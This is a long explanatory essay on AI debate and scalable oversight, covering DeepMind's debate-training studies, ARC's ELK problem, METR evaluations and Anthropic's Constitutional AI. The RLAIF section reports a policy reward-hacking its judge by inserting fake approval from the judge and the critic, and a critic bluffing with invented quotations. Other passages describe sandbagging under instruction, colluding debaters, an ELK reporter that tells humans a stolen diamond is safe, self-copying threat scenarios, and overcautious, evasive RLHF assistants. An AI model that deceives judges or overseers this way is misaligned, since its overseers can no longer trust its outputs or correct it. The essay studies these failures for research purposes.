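| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | The same model | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most relevant judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments, and arguments from a copy of itself could not help Pro 1.5 judge better. With those two judges, debate gave a small benefit or none.

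In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested pairs of much more recent models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro debating before Gemini 3 Flash. Debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was capable enough. This fits Irving's 2019 guess that debate doesn't work below some threshold.

Two other results from 2024 were mildly discouraging for anyone who wanted to train with debate. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, although the theory relies on later rounds to narrow the disagreement. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts didn't make judges noticeably more accurate either. This selection is a rough imitation of training that takes less compute, because it also favours whatever the model predicts will persuade.

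Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, as it would in training. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would therefore also be right 84% of the time, but would teach it nothing. Judges who heard only a single consultant behaved rather like this, and were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. When the model faced an opponent, judges caught far more of its wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. That is a decent trade if the aim is to correct a model's mistakes, even though the judges' overall accuracy was no higher and in some cases fell.

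Judges were also slightly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, and every debater did better when arguing for the right answer. But companies had already trained all these models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. OpenAI's experiments with people had faced the same difficulty because the liars were inexperienced.

The study involved no training, and Kenton and colleagues named training as the obvious next step. Arnesen, Rein and Michael took that step first, two months later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training debaters through self-play made the judge more accurate, which earlier attempts at training had failed to show. But this was again a reading task with two given answers, and the debaters had to defend the wrong one half the time. The result didn't show whether debate could teach a model to produce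 better answers of its own.

### Training an answerer against a critic

In August 2026, DeepMind published its own training study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), which put debate to a more practical use than the 2018 paper had. A model trained for long enough with RLAIF learns to give wrong answers that the judge rates highly, and the researchers asked whether a critic could prevent this. Four of the eleven authors had also worked on the 2024 study, but none had written the 2018 paper.

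The motive was a forecast that companies will use current models as judges when they train the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton make this forecast in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, because many important tasks have no answer key. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the code is easy to maintain, and people can't quickly judge an attempt that runs to millions of words. The two also worry that a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn that the ends justify the means, and act that way in other situations.

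The experiment nevertheless used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. A program can check the answers to these problems, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. They hid the correct answers from the judge and didn't use them in debate training.

The model in training, called the policy, was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

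A debate in the main experiment works as follows:

1. Alice, the generator, reads the problem and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of the eight votes in her favour. Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

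Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, so every update to one changes the other. Both can reason before they write, but neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The researchers limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward if he went over.

To work out how much each turn contributed to a win, the system picks one turn at random and plays the debate once up to that point. It then writes several versions of that turn, plays the debate to the end from each one, and compares the rewards. Roughly half of each batch therefore trains Alice and half trains Bob.

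As in the 2018 proposal, the finished model would answer without debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest case he can whether or not his client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as the pressure improves Alice's solutions.

### What the critic prevented

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which has no opposing debater. They also trained a model with rewards based directly on the answer key, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This gives a rough ceiling on what a perfect judge could achieve.

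They tracked the quality of the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP and FN count its mistakes, wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth has an MCC of about 0. Accuracy can make a bad judge look good. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything is right about 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

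Under RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. Under debate the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. On problems held back from training, the peaks were:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

Debate thus gained about 2.1 percentage points out of a possible 4.7. With the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that it recovered is

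(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

or 45%. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The researchers ran RLAIF three times and debate four times, but trained on verifiable rewards only once. If the true ceiling were one point higher, the share would drop to 37%. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, and acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as if they were independent.

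Debate's gain in peak accuracy is small, but comparing peaks makes RLAIF look better than it would in practice. The researchers could find RLAIF's peak only because they had the answers. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, and a company that trained for too long would end up with a worse model. Debate's main advantage is that training for too long harms the model much less.

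The transcripts show how Alice fooled the judge. In the RLAIF runs, she began writing comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one late example, a boss puts nine letters one at a time, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The correct answer is 704, which includes cases where the secretary has already typed letter 9 or the boss delivers it late in the afternoon. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. She filled her solution with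 remarks that Bob couldn't find any flaws and that the judge thought the logic was good, and the real judge accepted it.

In one run that worked as debate should, Alice gave a wrong answer to a minimization problem, and Bob noticed that her value couldn't occur. Her argument needed an equation to have three positive solutions, but at her supposed minimum it had only one. Bob explained this in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against her.

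Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy. In early tests, a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice did no better than RLAIF, so they concluded that Bob has to keep learning. However, they note that Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts, found that a critic helped but that improving it added little. The findings may not conflict, because selecting among a model's existing attempts can't teach it anything new, but it is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from competition.

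When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did clearly worse on new problems, while the RLAIF model's ability to persuade the judge carried over much better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the question. If so, a model could learn to exploit those weaknesses from a small number of tasks and then do it on any task.

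### Weaker judges and dishonest debaters

The 2018 theory suggests that a weak judge should gain most from additional turns. To test this, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, which left the judge hardly able to solve the problems on its own. They also added a third turn in which Alice replies to Bob.

With this weakened judge, the three-turn debate preserved the judge's MCC best, followed by the two-turn debate and then RLAIF. The accuracy of Alice's answers followed the same order. The third turn almost made up for the weakening of the judge, bringing accuracy close to that of the two-turn debate with the normal judge. In early tests with the normal judge, a third turn had made no difference.

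The debates were less impressive, and neither debater had learned to argue well. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, often in capital letters. Alice replied with bold type and accusations of her own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics after hearing both, and Alice's first answers improved.

In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she did, though not always subtly. In one case she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." After training she ignored the instruction and reached about her usual peak accuracy, with or without Bob, probably because a correct solution is the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model that had learned bad aims in earlier training might be much harder to correct than one that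 had only received a bad instruction.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both sides really try to win, and that two already misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore want to start debate training while a model is still aligned enough not to collude.

### The critic cheats too

In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

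Bob has a built-in advantage. He sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any possible attack. She also can't answer him in the two-turn game, so only the judge can refute him if he lies.

The 150-word limit keeps the game balanced, but it could also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, he didn't become an honest critic. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward was always 1 − *r*, so agreeing lowered it, and by the end he rarely agreed. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

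A separate experiment suggests that Bob knew more than he could convey. He learned to judge solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. This is a serious limit on debate, which needs critics who can convince the judge of the truth as well as recognize it.

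In a concurrent study described by Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on mathematics with a critic and a weaker judge, starting from the open model Qwen3-30B. The answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse as training continued. Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in how hard the problems were for each model. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. The Gemini policy still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticizing solutions.

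That may be right, but the studies also used different models, judges and amounts of training, so nobody can yet tell which difference mattered. They do agree that answers can improve even while the critic behaves badly, and that a critic will cheat if the rules let it. A company that wanted to add debate to RLAIF would therefore have to find rules that work for its own judge and tasks, and perhaps new ones whenever the models change.

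### What stands between the experiment and a product

Debate training is also slower than RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch went toward improving Alice's solutions, so she took longer to reach her peak. Because Alice and Bob share weights, training one may interfere with the other. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. Debate also makes the software more complex and the training harder to manage.

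The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds outside mathematics. A judge can check a calculation, but it has less to check when two debaters disagree about whether an essay is good. Mathematics was also a slightly awkward test, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. If Bob finds a faulty step, the answer may still be right, and the judge has to solve the problem itself to find out, which debate should make unnecessary. The obfuscated arguments that stopped the experiments at OpenAI probably had little chance to appear, since a competition solution is short enough for the judge to read in full.

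The paper reports a research experiment, not how Google trains its released Gemini models. Using debate in a product would make little sense for competition mathematics, because checking the answers directly is simpler and reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues call their results an encouraging early step. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to move on to tasks without answer keys, where they could use a more powerful model's answers instead and test whether debate helps smaller models agree with them.

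## The Alignment Research Center and METR: Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes

By the end of 2020, Christiano and Barnes were the two main researchers left on OpenAI's human debate experiments. Both later moved to organizations that don't train frontier models, so their work there could influence production training only if a company adopted it.

In his April 2021 announcement of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano wrote that he had left OpenAI at the end of January and was working alone at the new nonprofit for the time being. He planned to start with theory and test the results later, and he thought there was a good chance that leading AI companies would put them into practice.

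### Why Christiano left

Christiano wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on a forum that spring, that he had generally expected to return to theory and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He told TIME he had spent four years on experiments largely because experimental alignment research was so undeveloped and he could help get it started. He still thought OpenAI's alignment team was a good place to apply.

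Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper with Irving, wrote in the thread that he would probably have left sooner "if Geoffrey Irving's departure hadn't left me managing the alignment team." The upheaval of the late 2020 exits made it feel like a good time to hand over his team, although he admitted that this might be a rationalization. He also told TIME that AI companies need outside pressure from people "who aren't seen as lab partisans."

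ARC's goal was ambitious. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that someone could devise an algorithm that looks on paper like it should align very powerful systems. Most people around him thought the chance was much lower.

### What a model knows and doesn't report

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem ARC had chosen, known as ELK. A model may have worked out a fact that would change people's minds about its plans, but nothing in its output reveals that fact. ELK is the problem of how to train the model to report it.

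Their main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI system that operates the machinery uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose video gets the highest rating. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the video.

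One plan might keep the thieves out, while another might let them take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos would look the same, but the predictor could hardly forecast the second one correctly unless it represented the trick internally. ARC wanted to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

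The simplest way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, people can see what happened, and the reporter learns from their answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would pass this training:

- The **direct translator** looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

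The honest model and the human simulator give identical answers whenever people understand what happened, so training does not clearly favour the honest one. They differ only when a plan fools people, in which case the human simulator reports a stolen diamond as safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

### Why debate might not be enough

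Better-informed people could supply harder training cases. Suppose a person might think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. Someone operates the vault, deliberately exploits weakness 9, and records what really happened. An observer who checks only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, so training selects against it. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets the answer right, but it still fails on any trick that depends on something people don't know.

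So people need to learn more about the world. AI assistants trained with debate and amplification could teach the operator new facts, and the operator could then set up and label tricks that nobody would have thought of before. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants describe what they find as honestly as they can, which sets aside obfuscated arguments and every other known difficulty with debate. They still find a case in which the reporter misleads people.

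Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's numbers little by little until its predictions improve, whether or not the result makes sense to a person. But debate assistants have to give explanations that a person can follow, and for some kinds of knowledge that may take far more computing power. The report's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A future version might predict how a protein folds, while a model that could explain why it folds that way might need much more computing power to train.

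The cost matters because ARC wanted a method that takes only slightly more computing power than training the same system without safety measures. Otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it. The argument then goes like this:

1. Within the budget, the assistants teach people everything they can explain.
2. The better-informed people label the training cases, and as far as anyone can tell they get all of them right.
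3. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people matches every label.
4. The predictor still contains knowledge that nobody could explain within the budget, perhaps about an odd effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.
5. The system uses that effect to hide a theft, and the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe.

In OpenAI's physics debates, the honest debater knew that the answer was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. In ARC's case, the judge can't learn enough with a practical amount of resources, even if the debaters have done everything right. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he now considered the most severe to be those that remain even if both methods work. ARC's report gives this as the reason for its focus, which means he moved past debate by choice. He couldn't have trained debaters on frontier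 models at ARC, but he also no longer thought debate's difficulties were the most important to solve.

The report also considers imitative generalization, the search for written instructions that Barnes had explained with pictures of huskies. That search could use gradient descent directly, so it might keep up with the predictor. But the best description of the world it finds may contain nothing a person would recognize as a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to answer the question. A footnote suggests an unusual kind of debate for the same purpose, in which the debaters propose whole models of the world and test them against the training data. Each "move" would be about as large as the debater itself.

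Christiano and colleagues then tried to make training penalize the human simulator directly. The simulator has to reproduce a person's entire reasoning, while the direct translator only has to look things up, so a penalty on complexity or computing time might favour the translator. But translation takes more work as the predictor's model of the world becomes larger and stranger. They thought a penalty on computing time was the more promising of the two, and left it as an open problem.

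This is a worst-case argument. Under ARC's rules, one researcher proposes a training method and another tries to describe a single consistent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. The argument therefore doesn't show that debate would fail on real models, and *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's public call for solutions, acknowledges that such situations may never come up in practice. The main question is how much of a capable model's knowledge people could understand, and with how much effort. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether language models mostly use human concepts. A method can also fall well short of ARC's standard and still be useful. For example, DeepMind's critic later improved a model's answers without conveying everything the model knew.

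ELK led ARC to heuristic arguments, which are mathematical explanations, looser than proofs, of why a neural network behaves as it does. If researchers could explain why the diamond normally stays visible on camera, they could flag any video in which it stays visible for some other reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC describes this as checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". It also proposes estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is small enough. The work now centres on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, the principle is that anything researchers can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well by analysing its structure. ARC is testing the idea on small networks with random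 weights, still far from the models that companies sell, and has started a public contest to improve its methods for these small networks. After a period in government, Christiano returned as executive director to pursue this agenda, which he calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### Barnes and the move to evaluations

Barnes's reasons for leaving debate are harder to establish than Christiano's. Her METR biography, *Beth Barnes*, mentions that at OpenAI she worked on scalable oversight and tested code models for misalignment before their release, so she had begun evaluating models before she left. By 2021 the debate team had moved on to other things, and she may have gone where she thought the useful work was.

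ARC hired Barnes in 2022. According to METR announcements collected in Pulse Augur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, she started a project there, ARC Evals, to test advanced models independently of the companies that build them, while Christiano stayed with theory. An early project page from METR lists Christiano and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky as advisers. It also mentions possible safety standards that companies would have to meet before going ahead with dangerous models, though the team wasn't sure it would write any. In 2023 the group left ARC and became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Christiano also served on its board, but METR's *Paul Christiano* states that he no longer has any connection with it.

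There is no sign that other members of the debate project followed Barnes to METR, though one advised it for a time. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report with two others, belonged to ARC's theory side, and a 2025 ARC staff list still names him as a research collaborator. Chris Painter is sometimes mentioned as well, but nothing connects him to the debate experiments.

Barnes explained METR's approach in *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). The team starts with a story about how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, for example by copying itself onto computers that nobody controls. It then asks what the system would have to do to succeed, such as find servers to run on while a government is trying to stop it, and turns those activities into tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly and a program can score. Each step loses some realism, partly because METR can't let a model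 commit actual crimes.

METR's tasks share some of the difficulties of debate. Barnes told Filan that her debate experiments had taught her how badly people can misunderstand what a researcher is asking. A research engineer from Anthropic scored nothing on one METR task because they spent all their time on an ambitious approach that failed, when a few simple steps would have earned points. A model might also fail for reasons that reveal little about its ability.

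Debate and evaluation also both depend on effort. A debate reveals little if the liar lies badly, as does an evaluation if the model doesn't show what it can do. When Barnes's team tested GPT-4 before its release, it also forecast how soon the public would get the model to do things the team had thought impossible. This happened less than the team expected, but Barnes still couldn't rule out that some untried technique would make GPT-4 much more capable. She would have been more reassured by finding a skill that a dangerous task requires and that a model can't learn even when trained directly on examples. But in most cases, a model with enough examples does about as well as people. The evaluator's problem is a practical one similar to ARC's, since both involve learning something about a model that its ordinary output doesn't reveal.

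The main difference is that debate provides a reward for training a model, while an evaluation measures what the model does. A company that learns from METR that its model is dangerous still needs some way to make the model safe, and debate could be one. An outside group can also run evaluations without a frontier model of its own, as long as companies give it access to theirs. Barnes wrote in a forum comment that the companies' limited willingness to share access and information held METR back more than its own limited staff did. She sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with this work.

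Evaluators face a limit much like the one debate was meant to overcome. METR is now best known for timing skilled people on computer tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Barnes told Filan that tasks get harder to build and check as they take longer and require rarer expertise. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure lengths beyond 16 hours.

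### Barnes's advice on debate experiments

In 2025, Barnes commented on a forum post about prover-estimator debate, the variant from Irving's UK team. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

Barnes saw two grounds for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. They may be harder to construct than her original recipe implied, or the honest side may usually have a short, robust argument available. She allowed that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. On another post, she suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about whether a number is prime, to find out what makes it difficult. A liar has to spread the error thinly over many claims, and she suspected that this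 is often hard in ways researchers could recognize.

The second hope is to find rules for judging whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Debaters arguing over whether a number is prime have mathematical concepts that quickly show whether a proposed step is right, but they have nothing similar when arguing over the number's factors. Such rules would let judges trust some long arguments that they now have to reject. Barnes noted that this still wouldn't solve ELK, because a model may have knowledge that it can't support with an argument a person could understand.

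She wanted experiments to use well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also thought researchers should ask whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin. Testing for statistical significance requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

An experimenter needs about 1,250 debates for each method to detect a rise in judges' accuracy from 70% to 75% under the usual statistical conventions. But if judges are right in 30 debates out of 30, the experimenter can be fairly sure that their true success rate is above 90%, since a 90% rate would produce such a run only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). An experimenter who needs only 30 debates can spend hours on each.

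OpenAI's team set itself such a standard in 2019, while DeepMind's 2024 study compared methods. Someone planning new debate experiments replied to Barnes that studies since her own had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. If that is right, the fact that later researchers rarely reported the problem isn't much evidence that it has gone away.

### Christiano in government and on OpenAI's board

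Christiano first worked in government at the US AI Safety Institute, and his website listed him in 2024 as its head of AI safety. He stayed on as an adviser after the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The OpenAI Foundation describes his work at both as evaluating frontier models, including abilities relevant to national security, and finding ways to reduce the risks.

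In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a full member of the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported less precisely that he was joining both boards. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. At CAISI he has to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

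In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He believed that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

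Christiano fears that AI agents learn to seek power and cover their tracks when companies train them to earn as much reward as possible. This worry is connected to debate because DeepMind had just reported that a critic could reduce reward hacking, a milder form of the same problem. But he doesn't mention debate in the statement. He asks developers for stronger safeguards, open sharing of evidence about risks, shared standards and, if necessary, slower development.

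The appointment gives him influence over how OpenAI manages risk, but no research team. He could press the company to show that its training methods are safe, and its researchers might then reconsider debate. He seems unlikely to ask for it by name. Barnes already thought in 2021 that he didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate itself.

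## Anthropic: debate at a company led by one of its authors

Christiano and Barnes gave up any direct say in how a company trains its models when they left OpenAI, but Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds and sells the Claude series of frontier models. Debate remained a research project at Anthropic even though Amodei was sympathetic to it and had the means to use it. The company's best-known training method became Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against a list of written principles.

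### Did Amodei think debate was unnecessary?

Irving's account of an old disagreement with Amodei offers one possible reason. When the 80,000 Hours host asked why people at AI companies are more optimistic about alignment than he is, Irving traced the difference to 2018 or 2019, when he and Amodei "literally sketched this on blackboards". He recalled that Amodei expected good behaviour to last as models grew, and that he himself didn't. He also suspected an "evaporative cooling effect", which would leave the companies with the people who trust generalization most.

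Someone who held the view Irving describes would have little use for debate, because on that view people could train a model on the tasks they can check and rely on its good behaviour to carry over to the rest. But Irving's account is one side's recollection, given about seven years later, and Amodei's own words only partly support it.

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group that left to found Anthropic believed models get better with more computing power, almost without end, but also need alignment work, because computing power alone doesn't give a model its values. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that year that values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale". This doesn't contradict Irving, because Amodei could believe both that developers have to train good values into a model and that those values will last once they are there.

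Elsewhere in the 2023 interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that existing methods work on today's tasks, but that it is always an open question whether a more powerful model, or the same model in a new situation, would still be aligned. He hoped to find out through mechanistic interpretability, which he compared to an X-ray because it tries to work out what a neural network is doing internally.

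He gave another reason for debate's slow progress. He said the OpenAI researchers had thought in 2018 that human feedback wouldn't quite work and that debate and amplification would go further. But a debate is useful for training only if it is coherent enough for a human to judge, which takes models at the frontier or, on some topics, beyond it. He thought inventing a method was a very small part of the work.

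Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses the same argument to justify the company's existence. It names debate and Constitutional AI as methods that only work on large models, so safety researchers need an organization that has such models. Anthropic sells large models and therefore has an interest in this argument, but its own experience supports it. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research report posted on a forum, earlier attempts at debate there failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent over several rounds.

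### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic first trained its assistants with RLHF. Paid workers compared answers, sometimes for helpfulness and sometimes for harmlessness. They rewarded evasive answers because these were harmless. As a result, the assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

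Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgments about harmlessness with a model's. Amodei and Askell were among the authors, as was Ethan Perez, who had led the red-teaming project at DeepMind. The method has two stages. In the first, a model rewrites its own bad answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app.
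2. The researchers tell the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. They tell it to rewrite the answer, and it now advises against the hacking.
4. The model repeats the criticism and revision, four times in all for each request. Each time, the researchers draw one of 16 written principles at random to guide it. These principles are the "constitution".
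5. A fresh model learns to imitate the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a preference model on these choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, and use its scores as the reward.

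People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. They supplied none for harmlessness, but paid workers rated the resulting models as more harmless than the ones trained with RLHF, and the models were almost never evasive. Training them for too long produced a mild form of the reward hacking that DeepMind later studied in RLAIF. For example, when asked whether white people are superior, one model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

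### How it differs from debate

Both methods use a model's criticism to improve another answer, but for different purposes:

| | Debate | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who criticises an answer | An opponent | The model that wrote it |
| What the critic earns by refuting it | A higher reward, at the other side's expense | Nothing |
| What happens after a criticism | The other debater can dispute it | The model rewrites its answer |
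| What the judge reads | The answers and the arguments about them | Two answers and a written principle |
| Whom the verdict trains | Both debaters | The answering model |

Constitutional AI uses criticism only in its first stage, before reinforcement learning, so no model is rewarded for finding faults. When Bai and colleagues skipped the criticism and simply asked for a better answer, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, although its revised answers were usually less harmful. Bai and colleagues kept the step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Constitutional AI is therefore not a simple form of debate, since the part that most resembles debate contributed little to the results.

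The two methods also address different problems. Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting tens of thousands of human judgments about cases most adults can judge, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They also wanted to state the model's goals in sentences that anyone could read. Debate is meant for answers that people can't judge even when they try. Bai and colleagues write that AI supervision could work for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities keep pace and it stays aligned. The 2018 debate paper proposed a method intended to work with a supervisor much weaker than the system.

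But for a company with a product to improve, Constitutional AI was much easier to adopt than debate. Once the AI verdicts were ready, the rest of the training was the same as in RLHF, which Anthropic already ran. Staff could change the model's behaviour by rewriting a principle, without paying for new human judgments. Constitutional AI also fixed a fault that any user of the assistant would notice. Debate required models to argue over several rounds, which Anthropic's couldn't yet do, and it was expected to help most with questions that few customers were asking in 2022. Even a company fully convinced by the debate paper might have chosen Constitutional AI.

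### Getting good answers from an unreliable assistant

Anthropic continued to look for ways to supervise models on harder questions. Sam Bowman, who also had a research group at New York University (NYU), led much of this work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) adopted a test called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results at the end.

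Bowman and colleagues list debate among the methods that researchers could test this way, and note that nobody had yet shown in experiments that it works. They thought debate suited this kind of test because a debater assigned the wrong answer has to mislead people, so even a well-behaved model gives them practice with an untrustworthy one.

In their own, simpler experiment, people chatted with an Anthropic assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialized subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they depended on the assistant to find the relevant parts.

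| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, according to earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than either did alone, but the study was small, with four people and 100 questions for each result that involved participants. The researchers had hired five people for each of the two tasks but excluded the best one from each group, because those two beat the assistant without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer.

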